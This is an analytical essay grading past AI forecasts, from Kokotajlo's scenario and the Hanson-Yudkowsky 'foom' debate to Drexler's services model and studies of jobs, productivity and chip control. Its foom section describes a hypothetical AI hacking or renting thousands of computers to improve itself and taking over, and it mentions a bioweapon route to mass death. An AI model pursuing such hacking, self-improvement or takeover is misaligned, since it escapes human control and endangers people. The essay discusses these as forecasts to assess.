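The AI in the 2026 chapter is much weaker than the actual AI of 2026. It does what people in 2021 hoped to do with GPT-3. Nothing in the chapter comes close to the Navier–Stokes solution.

Kokotajlo had planned to continue the story at a faster pace. In a note added after ChatGPT came out, he said that his median date for advanced AI had been around 2029 when he wrote the story, and that AI takes over the world in his unfinished chapter for 2027. Readers can therefore check only the milder chapters so far. He suspected that many people who expected decades of slow progress had found the story plausible without noticing where it was heading.

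### Technical and social claims

The 2025 grader had the impression that the story's technical claims were more accurate than its claims about society. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, went through the story and agreed, listing mostly technical hits and mostly political or cultural misses. Those lists slightly exaggerate the contrast. They omit the technical misses on games and efficiency, and the hits include the chatbots' talk of feelings, which depends on what users find boring and what companies find embarrassing.

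Sorting the story's main claims from all five chapters gives a less tidy result:

| Subject | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and training | Chatbots in 2022; largest training run of 2024; longer runs and cooperating agents in 2025; useful assistants in 2026 | Expert-level Diplomacy (came three years earlier) | Agents trained on games; tenfold gain in efficiency |
| Business and supply | Revenue covers training costs; no jump in world growth; chip shortage in 2026 | Hundreds of millions of chatbot users (too low) | End of the chip shortage in 2024; slower user growth in 2024 |
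| Politics and public life | Inconclusive tests for treachery | Chip export controls (came two years earlier); chatbots that talk about their feelings | Mass propaganda; split internet; Kamala Harris's election in 2024 |

On Arb's scale for correctness, the claims about models average 1.3, those about business 1.2 and those about politics and public life 0.7. These averages support the grader's impression, but the gap is between politics and the other two groups. With only 19 claims, a few different choices would change the averages. For instance, counting each part of the propaganda forecast separately would make the politics average much lower.

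Distance in time could also explain some of the gap. Most of the political claims first appear in the chapter for 2024, and the grader's scores fall with every year. But the predictions of reasoning models and useful assistants were for 2025 and 2026, and they did well, so subject seems to have mattered more than distance. The story has a single author, so differences between forecasters can't explain the gap, but differences in his expertise might. Kokotajlo had studied AI closely and had no comparable background in elections or media.

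### The grade

Kokotajlo was right about the direction of AI technology and of the AI business, and wrong about propaganda and the internet.

He correctly described how text predictors would lead to chatbots, written reasoning and groups of agents, which is the most valuable part of the story. He was wrong about the role of games, how the chip shortage would develop and what would divide the internet.

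His figure for the largest training run of 2024 was within a factor of two of Epoch AI's estimates. His figure for chatbot users was several times too low, and the one for the gain in efficiency was about 24 times too low. He also underestimated what AI could do by 2026.

He was most accurate about timing, which is unusual for a forecast with this many dates. Most of the technical steps came within about a year of when he predicted. The two clearest exceptions, Diplomacy and the chip controls, both came earlier than he expected.

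## One system or an economy of many: Hanson, Yudkowsky and Drexler

Kokotajlo assumed in his story that several companies would sell AI to millions of customers, but in 2008 this was still in dispute. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expected an economy full of AI systems that share their advances and grow together. Yudkowsky, whose institute then hoped to build a self-improving AI, thought a single project could leave the rest of the world behind within weeks or even hours, an event he called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts, a live debate from 2011 and some later essays.

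Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century and would matter enormously. They disagreed about the chance that one hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Kaj Sotala's summary in the book gives Hanson's estimate as below 1 percent and Yudkowsky's as above 10 percent.

### Hanson's argument from growth

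Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are good for improving one another. It keeps the improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work, and described the closest real attempt he knew of. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team understood computers, the most powerful invention of the century, better than almost anyone, yet by the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

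Hanson then turned to history, where he counted only three events that had suddenly and lastingly raised the rate of growth: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Chimpanzees gained nothing from the first, but latecomers to farming and industry still gained a great deal. He attributed the difference mainly to leaking information and shared standards, which let competitors copy whoever is ahead. AI designs varied widely in 2008, as car designs had when some cars still ran on steam. He expected AI to settle on a common design as cars did, so that an improvement to one system would help the others.

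Hanson also thought that AI's abilities would come mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources", with new designs as "minor additions". This is a structural analysis of how innovations spread, and it does not depend on how well any program performed in 2008. He admitted that three events make a weak guide, but he preferred concepts that economists had tested on real growth to concepts newly invented for AI.

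### Yudkowsky's argument from minds

Yudkowsky compared AI with the origin of human intelligence. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 percent of their DNA and have similarly organized brains, but only humans build cities. He took this as weak evidence that intelligence has a threshold, beyond which a few more changes to a mind's design make it far more powerful.

If a constant team of researchers improves an AI by the same amount each year, its ability grows linearly, $y = mt$. If the AI does the research itself, each improvement speeds up the next, as when an investor reinvests the interest on a bond. The simplest model of this feedback is $dy/dt = my$, which gives exponential growth. Yudkowsky argued that real self-improvement would either stall or explode, because steady growth would need exactly the right amount of diminishing returns.

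The gap between stalling and exploding may be wider than he thought. Suppose that

$\dfrac{dy}{dt} = m\,y^{a}$

where $a$ measures how strongly ability feeds back into progress. When $a = 1$, every doubling takes equally long. When $a = 1.1$, each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the one before, and when $a = 0.9$, about 7 percent more. At 1.1 the formula does reach infinity, but if the first doubling takes a year, that takes about 15 years. At $a = 2$ it takes two years. So the argument depends on the size of $a$, and a comparison of humans with chimpanzees says very little about that.

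Yudkowsky doubted that any equation could predict AI's path, and he expected sudden jumps. A slowly improving AI might rent or hack thousands of computers and then improve quickly, much as a pile of uranium goes critical when somebody adds more. Human ancestors' brains took about five million years to grow fivefold, whereas an AI might acquire 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes. He expected the largest jump, the real "foom", when AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers.

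Yudkowsky also had to explain why a fast AI would become the single dominant one, since rivals might copy its advances. He thought they couldn't, because every AI project in 2008 had its own design and an improvement to one would be useless to another. Even two AIs with the same design, he argued, would develop their own concepts, and their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". He also thought the leading AI wouldn't need much equipment. His rough guess was that a mind as capable as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996.

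### The 2023 review

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn searched the book for claims that later evidence had tested. For each claim, 1a3orn asked whether Yudkowsky's or Hanson's followers would have been more surprised by what happened.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Better prediction, according to 1a3orn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-coded database of facts, promising? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
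| Which comes first, AI or a digital copy of a human brain? | The copy, by a small margin | AI | Yudkowsky, weakly |
| Can AIs pass on what they have learned? | Increasingly | Hardly | Hanson |
| Will a better design for one AI help others? | Yes | Rarely | Hanson |
| How much does compute matter? | A great deal | Much less than design | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge people have built up? | Yes | Mostly not | Unclear |
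| How many insights are missing? | Many small ones | A few big ones | Unclear |

1a3orn concluded that Hanson did a little better, though a reader who weighted Cyc heavily might call it a draw. The seven questions are side issues, since nobody has yet seen a "foom" or an economy run by AI.

The compute used in leading training runs doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020, which would have astonished anyone who had planned for an AI on a desktop. A commenter replied that it favors Yudkowsky's view when a model matches a predecessor ten times its size with a tenth of the training compute. At the growth rates Crox and Epoch AI measured, better methods account for a little over 40 percent of the doublings in effective compute. That share is too large to fit Hanson's phrase "minor additions". But Patel and Han found, on small models, that better data had contributed about twice as many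 doublings as better designs, and data is what Hanson meant by content.

**Sharing.** Nearly all leading models now use the same basic design, the Transformer, so an improvement for text can also help with images or speech. The evidence for Hanson is weaker on learned knowledge. 1a3orn noted that researchers can merge two networks by averaging their parameters, but commenters pointed out that this works only if both started from the same partly trained network. One commenter thought that independently trained language models could share almost nothing they had learned, except by training one on the other's output. Developers mostly train each new model from scratch, as Yudkowsky would have expected. This evidence should count as a clear win for Hanson on designs and a draw on learned knowledge.

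**Human knowledge.** In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky pointed out that it had discarded centuries of human expertise and improved. Hanson answered that his view had always allowed narrow tools to do this. DeepMind's later StarCraft player did start from human games, and language models start from much of what people have written. 1a3orn left the question open because it was uncertain in 2023 which kind of system would matter more. By 2026 language models clearly matter more, so their reliance on human knowledge now counts in Hanson's favor, even though reinforcement learning takes them beyond the text they began with.

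### Cyc and the basement

The best objection to Hanson's narrow win concerns Cyc, a project Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to give computers common sense by having people type it in. An entry might link the symbol for Bob to the symbol for engineer through the relation "works as". Yudkowsky suggested replacing every English name in such a system with a meaningless label and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play just as well after this change, but he thought it would show that Cyc contained almost no knowledge of the world.

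Hanson admired Cyc and expected AI to use it long before AI could learn from ordinary writing. He also dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea that a suitable mathematical design could reach human-level intelligence from raw data alone. The LessWrong user Zack M. Davis brought up both statements in the comments on an essay by Jotto999 (2022), *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. GPT-3 had already falsified the first and come close to falsifying the second. By 2011 Hanson allowed that Cyc might have the wrong content or format.

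Losing this question hurts Hanson's case more than one loss out of seven suggests. He was right that AI would need a huge amount of human knowledge, but he thought people would have to organise it for the machine first. Instead, a fairly simple network learned it from text that people had written for each other. Someone who acted on his view in 2008 might have spent the next decade entering facts into a database.

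Yudkowsky has since claimed that reality turned out to be further towards his side of the argument than his own position was, because systems with very simple designs generalise so widely. 1a3orn looked for a clear prediction of this in the book and found only that human-level AI would be able to work in many fields, which is a claim about breadth, not simplicity. Yudkowsky also conceded that capabilities had scaled up without the self-improvement he had thought necessary, which would mean he was wrong about the cause even if he was right about the result.

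Yudkowsky's expectations about the size of the leading project have held up badly. He had imagined a small team, or a machine in a basement. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote in the same discussion under Jotto999's essay that AI had become a field of billion-dollar projects, and that nine people taking over the world with AI looked even less plausible than in 2008. The user habryka replied that OpenAI had employed about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 for GPT-3, and that he expected small teams to keep producing leading work. Ten months later Davis counted 290 names on the list of contributors to GPT-4, and habryka said he had moved away from his earlier view.

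Christiano had described the question as whether a company worth 10 trillion dollars could suddenly grow to 300 trillion. Habryka's second reply, which the head count doesn't address, was that an AI could kill most people with a cheap biological weapon without any such growth. The size of the companies is therefore good evidence against Yudkowsky's picture of who would build the AI, but poor evidence against the disaster he feared.

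One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* thought the evidence already clearly favoured one side on two matters, though neither was settled. The commenter gave Yudkowsky the advantage on short timelines and very general systems, and Hanson the advantage on compute, huge investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. That seems a better verdict than a tally of seven questions of unequal weight. It also separates the two kinds of reasoning fairly well, because Hanson's successes are about money and industry and his failures are about how machines learn.

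### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, published *Reframing Superintelligence* in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2. He worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom also worked. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had helped popularise the idea of AI as a single agent pursuing its own goals. Drexler proposed an alternative he called Comprehensive AI Services.

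Drexler started from how people develop AI, which involves many separate tasks such as preparing data, writing code and testing models. Developers can automate these one at a time, which speeds up progress without any system having to rewrite itself. The result is a growing collection of services, each with a limited job. Once some of those services can develop new ones, the collection can expand to cover nearly anything people want done. Drexler regarded the whole collection as general intelligence, although no part of it needs lasting goals of its own. He concluded that a single all-purpose agent would offer "no compelling value" over the services and would be more dangerous. He still thought that the services could help somebody build such an agent, perhaps easily.

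The report was partly a recommendation, and only the descriptive part can be graded. Drexler graded it himself in 2023 and thought the abstract model "fits today's reality quite well", even though the technology had developed in a way he hadn't anticipated at all. He counted among the successes the use of language models to write training data and give feedback for other language models, which is AI speeding up AI development without any system modifying itself.

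Drexler made substantial concessions. He had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He had also argued that an all-purpose agent would be too complicated because somebody would have to build so many different functions into it. He now wrote that language models had significantly weakened that argument, and that general agents might be easier to achieve than he had thought.

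A critic on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, argued in 2023 that Drexler had missed the most important fact about the economics of AI. If it cost 1 trillion dollars to automate any one task from scratch, companies would begin with the most profitable task and work slowly down the list, and 100 tasks would cost 100 trillion. If instead a general model cost 999 billion to train and 1 billion to adapt to each task, the first task would still cost 1 trillion, but all 100 would cost only about 1.1 trillion. The economy would then go quickly from almost no automation to a great deal. That would be one big lump of innovation, which Hanson had thought unlikely, though it wouldn't require any AI to take over the world.

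The critic considered this an update to Drexler's model but still gave him credit for foreseeing millions of AIs instead of one. A commenter objected that the millions were copies with the same memories and nearly the same values, so if they ever pursued a goal together, they would act more like one agent than an economy. The critic answered that copies of GPT-4 didn't coordinate or make long-term plans, and that each just did the task it was given.

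### Copies in teams

By late 2026 the copies do coordinate. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, or about a century of work for a single agent. A temporary team with one assignment looks much like one of Drexler's services. But the abilities come from a few general models, which customers can use on a legal contract the next day, and companies sell agents that carry out whole projects. Drexler could call each project a bounded task, but his view that all-purpose agents would offer nothing special has held up poorly.

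Hanson's expectation that rivals would stay close has held up much better. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the frontier, and the best downloadable Chinese models are some months behind. No company has turned an early lead into a permanent one. Hanson predicted this for a technology with shared designs and information that leaks, but the companies also spend similar amounts, which would keep them close even if less leaked. Few companies can afford to compete, but that is a separate issue of chips and capital.

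None of this tests Yudkowsky's main claim. He expected the explosion once AI could do AI research at a human level, and AI's share of that research is still growing. The sevenfold speed-up in OpenAI's pretraining loss since February 2026 could be an early sign, but its cause is disputed, and it has taken months at a company with enormous computing resources. The most useful evidence would be the gap between the leader and its followers, which should grow quickly as AI takes over more of the research if Yudkowsky is right. Outsiders can't measure that gap well, because the leading laboratories have stronger models that they haven't released.

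*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a numerical test proposed by Christiano, who took up Hanson's side of the argument. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. At the usual 3 percent, doubling takes more than two decades, so the test hasn't begun. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Yudkowsky answered that he expects growth to stay at around 5 percent until everybody suddenly dies. On that view, ordinary growth figures are no evidence against him, and nobody could confirm his forecast in time to act on it.

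### The grades

| | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Drexler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Right about large rival projects, compute and content; wrong about Cyc and probably about brain copies | Right about general systems; wrong about small teams and modest hardware; takeover untested | Right that AI would speed its own development and work in teams; wrong about separate specialised systems |
| Mechanism | Partly right: shared designs kept rivals close, but networks learned from raw text | Wrong so far: generality came from scale, without self-improvement | Partly right: people and AI tools improve the next model, but one model serves many tasks |
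| Size | Missing | Untested | Missing |
| Timing | Much too late | No date for arrival; "weeks or hours" untested | Missing |

The evidence for judging Hanson's timing forecast comes from outside the debate. Hanson asked researchers how far their fields had moved towards human ability in 20 years. He extrapolated from their answers to estimate the wait for human-level ability, which Christiano put at about 300 years. Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogies, answered 5 percent, which at a constant pace leaves 380 years to go. In 2022 Christiano gave OpenAI's model ten puzzles of the kind Mitchell used, and it solved nine.

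## Jobs and productivity: automation estimates against adoption lags

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) examined which of 702 US occupations computers would be able to take over, and estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk. That figure became one of the most quoted in the debate about AI and work.

The automation estimate is a judgement about capability, because it depends on what machines can do. A few years later the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson made the structural argument that firms would have to reorganise around AI, however capable it was, before its benefits showed up in the economic statistics.

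### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 percent

Frey, an economist, and Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, began by labelling 70 occupations by hand with a group of other machine-learning researchers. An occupation got a 1 if they thought the best equipment of the day, given enough data, could do all of its tasks, and a 0 otherwise. They labelled only the jobs they felt surest about. Cashiers and loan officers got a 1, while surgeons and chief executives got a 0.

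To cover the other 632 occupations, they used O*NET, a US government database that scores jobs on standard attributes. They picked nine attributes to represent three abilities they expected machines to lack for at least a decade or two. Three of the attributes concern dexterity and work in cramped spaces, two concern creativity, and four concern social intelligence, such as negotiating or caring for others.

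Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical classifier to predict the hand labels from the nine scores, and used it to estimate every occupation's probability of automation. Telemarketers had the highest probability, at 99 percent, and recreational therapists the lowest, at 0.3 percent. Frey and Osborne counted occupations above 70 percent as high risk, and these employed 47 percent of the workers in their data, or about 65 million people.

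They tested the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and predicting the labels of the other half, repeating this for 100 random splits. Given one job labelled automatable and one labelled safe, the classifier ranked the pair correctly about 89 percent of the time. This shows that the labels followed a consistent pattern in the nine scores, but not that they were right, because the same people had labelled both halves.

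Some of the individual results are odd. The researchers had labelled waiters as safe, but the classifier gave them a 94 percent probability of automation, so they count towards the 47 percent at high risk. Barbers scored 80 percent and hairdressers 11 percent. The cut-off matters too, since janitors (66 percent) and housekeeping cleaners (69 percent) only just missed the high-risk group.

Frey and Osborne estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They wrote that they had not tried to estimate how many would disappear, which would also depend on wages, regulation and public resistance. Many people mistakenly quoted the figure as a forecast of unemployment.

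"The Future of Employment" (Frey and Osborne, 2013) predicted the order in which jobs would be automated. Most transport, factory and office-support jobs would go first. Automation would then slow while engineers worked on dexterity, and management, science and the arts would come last. Low-paid workers with little education would therefore be affected first.

### What language models upset

Ten years later, Frey and Osborne revisited their three bottlenecks in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. They conceded the most on social intelligence. In 2013 they had pointed out that chatbots still couldn't pass for human in an annual contest, even in plain text. Now they thought AI could take over any task that people do remotely. They expected travel agents to vanish, though their classifier had given that occupation a 10 percent chance of automation. They still considered work that depends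 on meeting people in person to be safe.

They conceded less on creativity. AI could recombine existing styles, and might write another Batman plot, but they didn't expect it to make conceptual leaps. Their example was Marcel Duchamp, who didn't get the idea of exhibiting a urinal from a dataset of impressionist paintings. They conceded very little on dexterity, and expected robots to stay mostly in warehouses and other orderly places, because a fatal crash can't be undone, whereas an editor can delete a reference that a chatbot has invented.

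In 2013 Frey and Osborne predicted which jobs would be automated first, and the order was partly wrong. Office support is exposed, as they expected. But writing, design and programming are also exposed to LLMs, though they were supposed to be automated near the end. Frey and Osborne also expected machines to take over truck driving soon, and people still drive nearly all trucks.

"The Future of Employment" (2013) said that much of software engineers' work might soon be automatable, and that big databases of code might eventually let algorithms learn to write programs to a specification. This describes well how coding models came about. Yet the paper's classifier gave developers of application software a 4 percent chance of automation, because it treated originality as a barrier. The forecast in the text was better than that number, but the number was more widely quoted.

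The reappraisal's own forecasts have done worse. Frey and Osborne thought LLMs might not improve far beyond the models of 2023, because text was running short and it wasn't obvious that developers would devote much more compute to training. They also expected LLMs to compete with average workers but not the best ones, which the Navier–Stokes solution refutes. They had attached the condition "in the absence of major breakthroughs", and large-scale reinforcement learning might count as one, but a forecast that excludes every breakthrough is of little use for planning.

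### Webb's patents

Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, measured jobs' exposure to AI by comparing the text of patents with the text of job descriptions, rather than by asking experts what machines could do. If many AI patents describe diagnosing conditions, and a doctor's listed tasks include diagnosing conditions, then doctors count as exposed. Brookings analysts adopted his measure in *What jobs are affected by AI* because researchers had had little time to see what businesses would mainly use AI for; patents at least record what inventors are working on.

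Webb ran the comparison separately for three technologies. Low-wage jobs were the most exposed to robots, middle-wage jobs to software, and high-wage, "non-routine" jobs to AI. This helps explain where Frey and Osborne went wrong. They asked about "computer-controlled equipment" of every kind and found that risk falls as pay rises, which resembles Webb's result for robots but is roughly the opposite of his result for AI.

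Webb published this when GPT-2 was the leading language model, so he can't have been extrapolating from chatbots. But exposure only means that the technology and the job involve similar tasks. A neurologist with a better diagnostic tool may lose work to it or see more patients. In a January 2020 revision, Webb assumed AI would displace workers as robots and software had, and estimated that it would then narrow the gap between high and low earners.

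### Why productivity might lag

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) treated AI as a likely general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the whole economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions, as steam power and electricity did. Firms have to change how they work to benefit from such a technology. Electric power, for example, took a generation to raise productivity because factory owners first had to work out new layouts.

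That work takes money and staff time, but most of what it produces, such as new procedures and trained employees, doesn't appear in the statistics as output. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. It adopts an AI system and takes ten workers off production for two years to redesign procedures. Each year of redesign raises the annual output of every production worker by 0.05 units, starting the following year.

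| Year | Making goods | Redesigning | Goods made | Goods per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 94.5 | 0.945 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 110 | 1.10 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 percent in year 2, although nobody has become worse at the job. It rises by 16 percent in year 4, partly because of work done earlier. If statisticians had counted the new procedures as output, valued at their production cost, measured productivity would not have fallen in year 2.

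For a whole economy with one kind of new capital, Brynjolfsson and colleagues' formula for the error reduces to:

$g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{measured}} = m \times s \times (g_I - g_K)$

Here $m$ is the hidden investment that accompanies each dollar of measured investment, and $s$ is measured investment as a share of output. $g_I$ and $g_K$ are the growth rates of that investment and of the capital stock. With $m = 3$ and $s = 2$ percent, official figures understate productivity growth by 1.2 percentage points if investment grows by 30 percent a year and the capital stock by 10 percent. If investment then stops growing while the stock still grows by 10 percent, official figures overstate productivity growth by 0.6 points. The J-curve is the path of this error over time, so the argument doesn't require measured productivity to fall in absolute terms.

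Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked whether AI could already explain the slowdown in US growth, which averaged 2.72 percent a year from 2000 to 2007 and 2.17 percent from 2010 to 2017. In a $19.5 trillion economy, the difference is worth about $107 billion a year. Companies' measurable investment in AI was between $26 billion and $39 billion, so to account for the difference, each dollar would have needed to come with $2.70 to $4.10 of unmeasured investment. They found that plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years, when companies spent far less on AI.

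The evidence was stronger for older technology than for AI. In the journal version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) calculated that productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official measure once hidden investment in computers and software was counted. They described the effects of AI as "small but growing".

All of these estimates depend on share prices. If investors value a firm at more than its recorded assets, the method attributes the excess to hidden investment and the cost of installing new capital. During a bubble, it would therefore count overpricing as useful reorganisation. This is a serious weakness now that AI has pushed share prices up.

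### The economy in 2026

Four years after ChatGPT, US productivity growth looks ordinary. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had risen by 2.1 percent in a year. That is at the low end of the range for the past two years and close to the average since the Second World War, which is about 2 percent.

Total growth looks better, at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, according to Axios (November 2026), but some of that comes from building AI systems rather than using them. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent. Most of that spending goes on imports. Adding the effect of the stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6 percent. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

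There is little sign of mass unemployment either. HRD America (December 2026) put the unemployment rate at 4.0 percent in November, though hiring had stalled. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, and the total equals about 0.3 percent of the jobs that Frey and Osborne put at high risk. The count is rough because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and because it leaves out jobs that went unfilled.

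Goldman also sees AI weighing on employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. These make an awkward list for the 2013 ranking:

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability |
|---|---|
| Graphic designers | 8% |
| Developers of application software | 4% |
| Customer service representatives | 55% |
| Market research analysts and marketing specialists | 61% |
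| Construction labourers | 88% |

None of the first four occupations was in the high-risk group. Construction labourers were, but Goldman estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. The 2013 ranking put graphic design at lower risk than plumbing, which scored 35 percent.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used US payroll records to follow individual workers' employment by age and occupation. Since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed, after controlling for changes at each firm. Older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys about chatbot use to official records for 11 exposed occupations in Denmark.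 Users reported saving about 3 percent of their working time, but the study found no detectable effect on pay or hours.

The two results can both be true, since a firm can stop hiring beginners without changing anything for its current employees. But the American result fits poorly with Frey and Osborne's later view. They had cited experiments in which AI helped novices most, including one in which customer service agents became 14 percent more productive. They therefore expected novices to move into skilled work and push down experienced workers' pay, much as Uber's arrival in a city had cut drivers' hourly earnings by about 10 percent. So far, novices seem to be the ones losing out, though the end of the technology industry's hiring boom in 2022 may explain some of this.

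### What would count against the delay argument

Ordinary productivity growth is consistent with the early part of a J-curve. It is equally consistent with AI not mattering much, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledged that the technology's promise might be unfounded. The gains could also be real but narrow. Call centres employed about 2.2 million Americans in 2015, out of some 122 million private-sector workers. If every call-centre worker became 14 percent more productive, private-sector productivity would see a one-time rise of roughly a quarter of a percent.

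The formula could help test which of these views is right. It implies that measured productivity growth should rise above its true rate when AI investment starts growing more slowly than the stock of AI capital. If companies cut back on AI spending and several years pass without such a rise, there was probably little hidden investment.

Comparing firms would give an answer sooner. If slow reorganisation is holding productivity back, firms that redesigned their work around AI early should by now be getting more output from the same staff than similar firms that bought the same tools but kept working as before.

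The argument could also fail in the opposite direction, with productivity jumping long before the history of electricity suggests, if AI agents can take over whole jobs without firms reorganizing around them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reasoned from technologies that couldn't help with their own installation, but AI can at least write the software and training manuals that firms need to adopt it.

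Without a time limit, though, someone who believes the adoption-lag argument can always answer that it is still too early. If the delay started with ChatGPT and lasted as long as electricity's, it would run into the 2040s. Anyone who uses the argument to predict AI's effects should say in advance how many years of ordinary growth would change their mind.

### The grades

| | Frey and Osborne | Webb | Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson |
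|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Right that computers would move beyond routine work; wrong about which workers would feel it first | Right that AI would reach skilled, non-routine work | Right so far about the delay; the later rise hasn't come |
| Mechanism | Right about dexterity; wrong about creativity and about social tasks done in text | Partly right: patents showed which tasks AI would reach, but not whether it would replace people | Well supported for computers and software; unproven for AI |
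| Size | 47 percent can't be graded, because it counts jobs that machines could do | Effect on pay untested | Missing for AI |
| Timing | "A decade or two" runs to 2033; order of the waves partly wrong | Missing | Missing |

Webb deserves the most credit for making a difficult prediction, because in 2019 most people expected automation to reach truck drivers before programmers. The delay argument deserves less credit than its record suggests, because until the predicted rise arrives, its forecast matches the baseline for structural claims, which is no change.

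## Who would control AI: chips, data and large firms

Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked when AI's gains would reach the economy. Others who made structural arguments in those years asked who would own the technology and collect the gains. Most expected a few winners, but they disagreed about which scarce resource would matter most. Some thought it would be data, which favoured China, and others thought it would be chips, which favoured the United States and its allies. Critics of the technology industry cared less about countries, because they thought a handful of large companies already held both resources.

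### The case for data

Kai-Fu Lee, who ran Google's business in China before starting a venture-capital fund in Beijing, argued in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that applying AI skilfully was China's best chance to catch up with the United States and perhaps overtake it. According to Fortune's (2018) summary of the book, AI was moving from an "Age of Discovery", which rewarded brilliant researchers, to an "Age of Implementation", in which competent engineers were enough and access to vast amounts of data mattered most.

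He set out the steps in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, the transcript of a talk from the same year. He considered deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, the only real breakthrough in 62 years of AI research. He saw no sign of another, so companies could spend years applying what researchers already knew. The United States had ten times as many top experts, but China had more ordinary engineers who build products.

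China also had three to four times as many users as the United States, and each left three to four times as much data because people in China did almost everything by phone, from renting bicycles to paying taxes. Together, these differences would give China 9 to 16 times as much data; Lee put the figure at ten. He thought that if two companies had equal skill and funding, the one with ten times the data would build the better AI. He said China's business AI could become more sophisticated than America's in as little as two years, according to NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Why China could win the ‘AI superpowers’ war against the US*.

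Lee's argument assumed that no "deep learning 2.0" was coming. He acknowledged that this assumption "may very well be wrong", and that if another breakthrough did come, the United States would probably lead. That breakthrough had arguably already come in 2017, when Google researchers published the Transformer, which American companies used to build GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Lee's argument looks structural, but it depended on a capability forecast that the methods of 2018 would last, and that forecast failed.

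He was also thinking of the wrong kind of data. Records of payments and bicycle rides help a company target advertisements or decide who gets a loan, but language models learned mostly from text on the open web, which laboratories in both countries could copy. Patel and Han found that better data mattered a great deal, but they were comparing public datasets, which a company can obtain without having a billion phone users.

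Lee's confidence in Chinese engineers has held up better. China has gained ground in research, where Lee thought it was weakest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) ranks China first in AI publications, citations and patents. China produced 33 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2021 and 41 in 2024.

### The case for computing power

*Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang 2018), which appeared six months before Lee's book, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Hwang, then at the MIT Media Lab, asked which parts of AI a government could control. Researchers published their results openly, the software was free, and more people were learning to use it every year. But chips came from a few companies with enormous factories that couldn't be moved. Nvidia had 73 percent of the market for GPUs, the graphics chips that also suit neural networks. The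 Taiwanese company TSMC had 59 percent of the market for making chips that other companies design, and one advanced factory could cost $20 billion. China consumed 57 percent of the world's chips but had only about 6 percent of the most advanced factories. Hwang concluded that international rivalry over AI would largely be rivalry over the chip supply.

He also thought computing power would increasingly replace data. A robot arm can practise on virtual objects, and DeepMind's AlphaZero had mastered Go and chess by playing against itself. A manufacturer with decades of records from its farm machinery might therefore lose the advantage of those records to a company that could afford to simulate the machinery. Hwang expected companies that already had a great deal of computing power, such as Google and Facebook, to benefit, while other industries rented AI from them.

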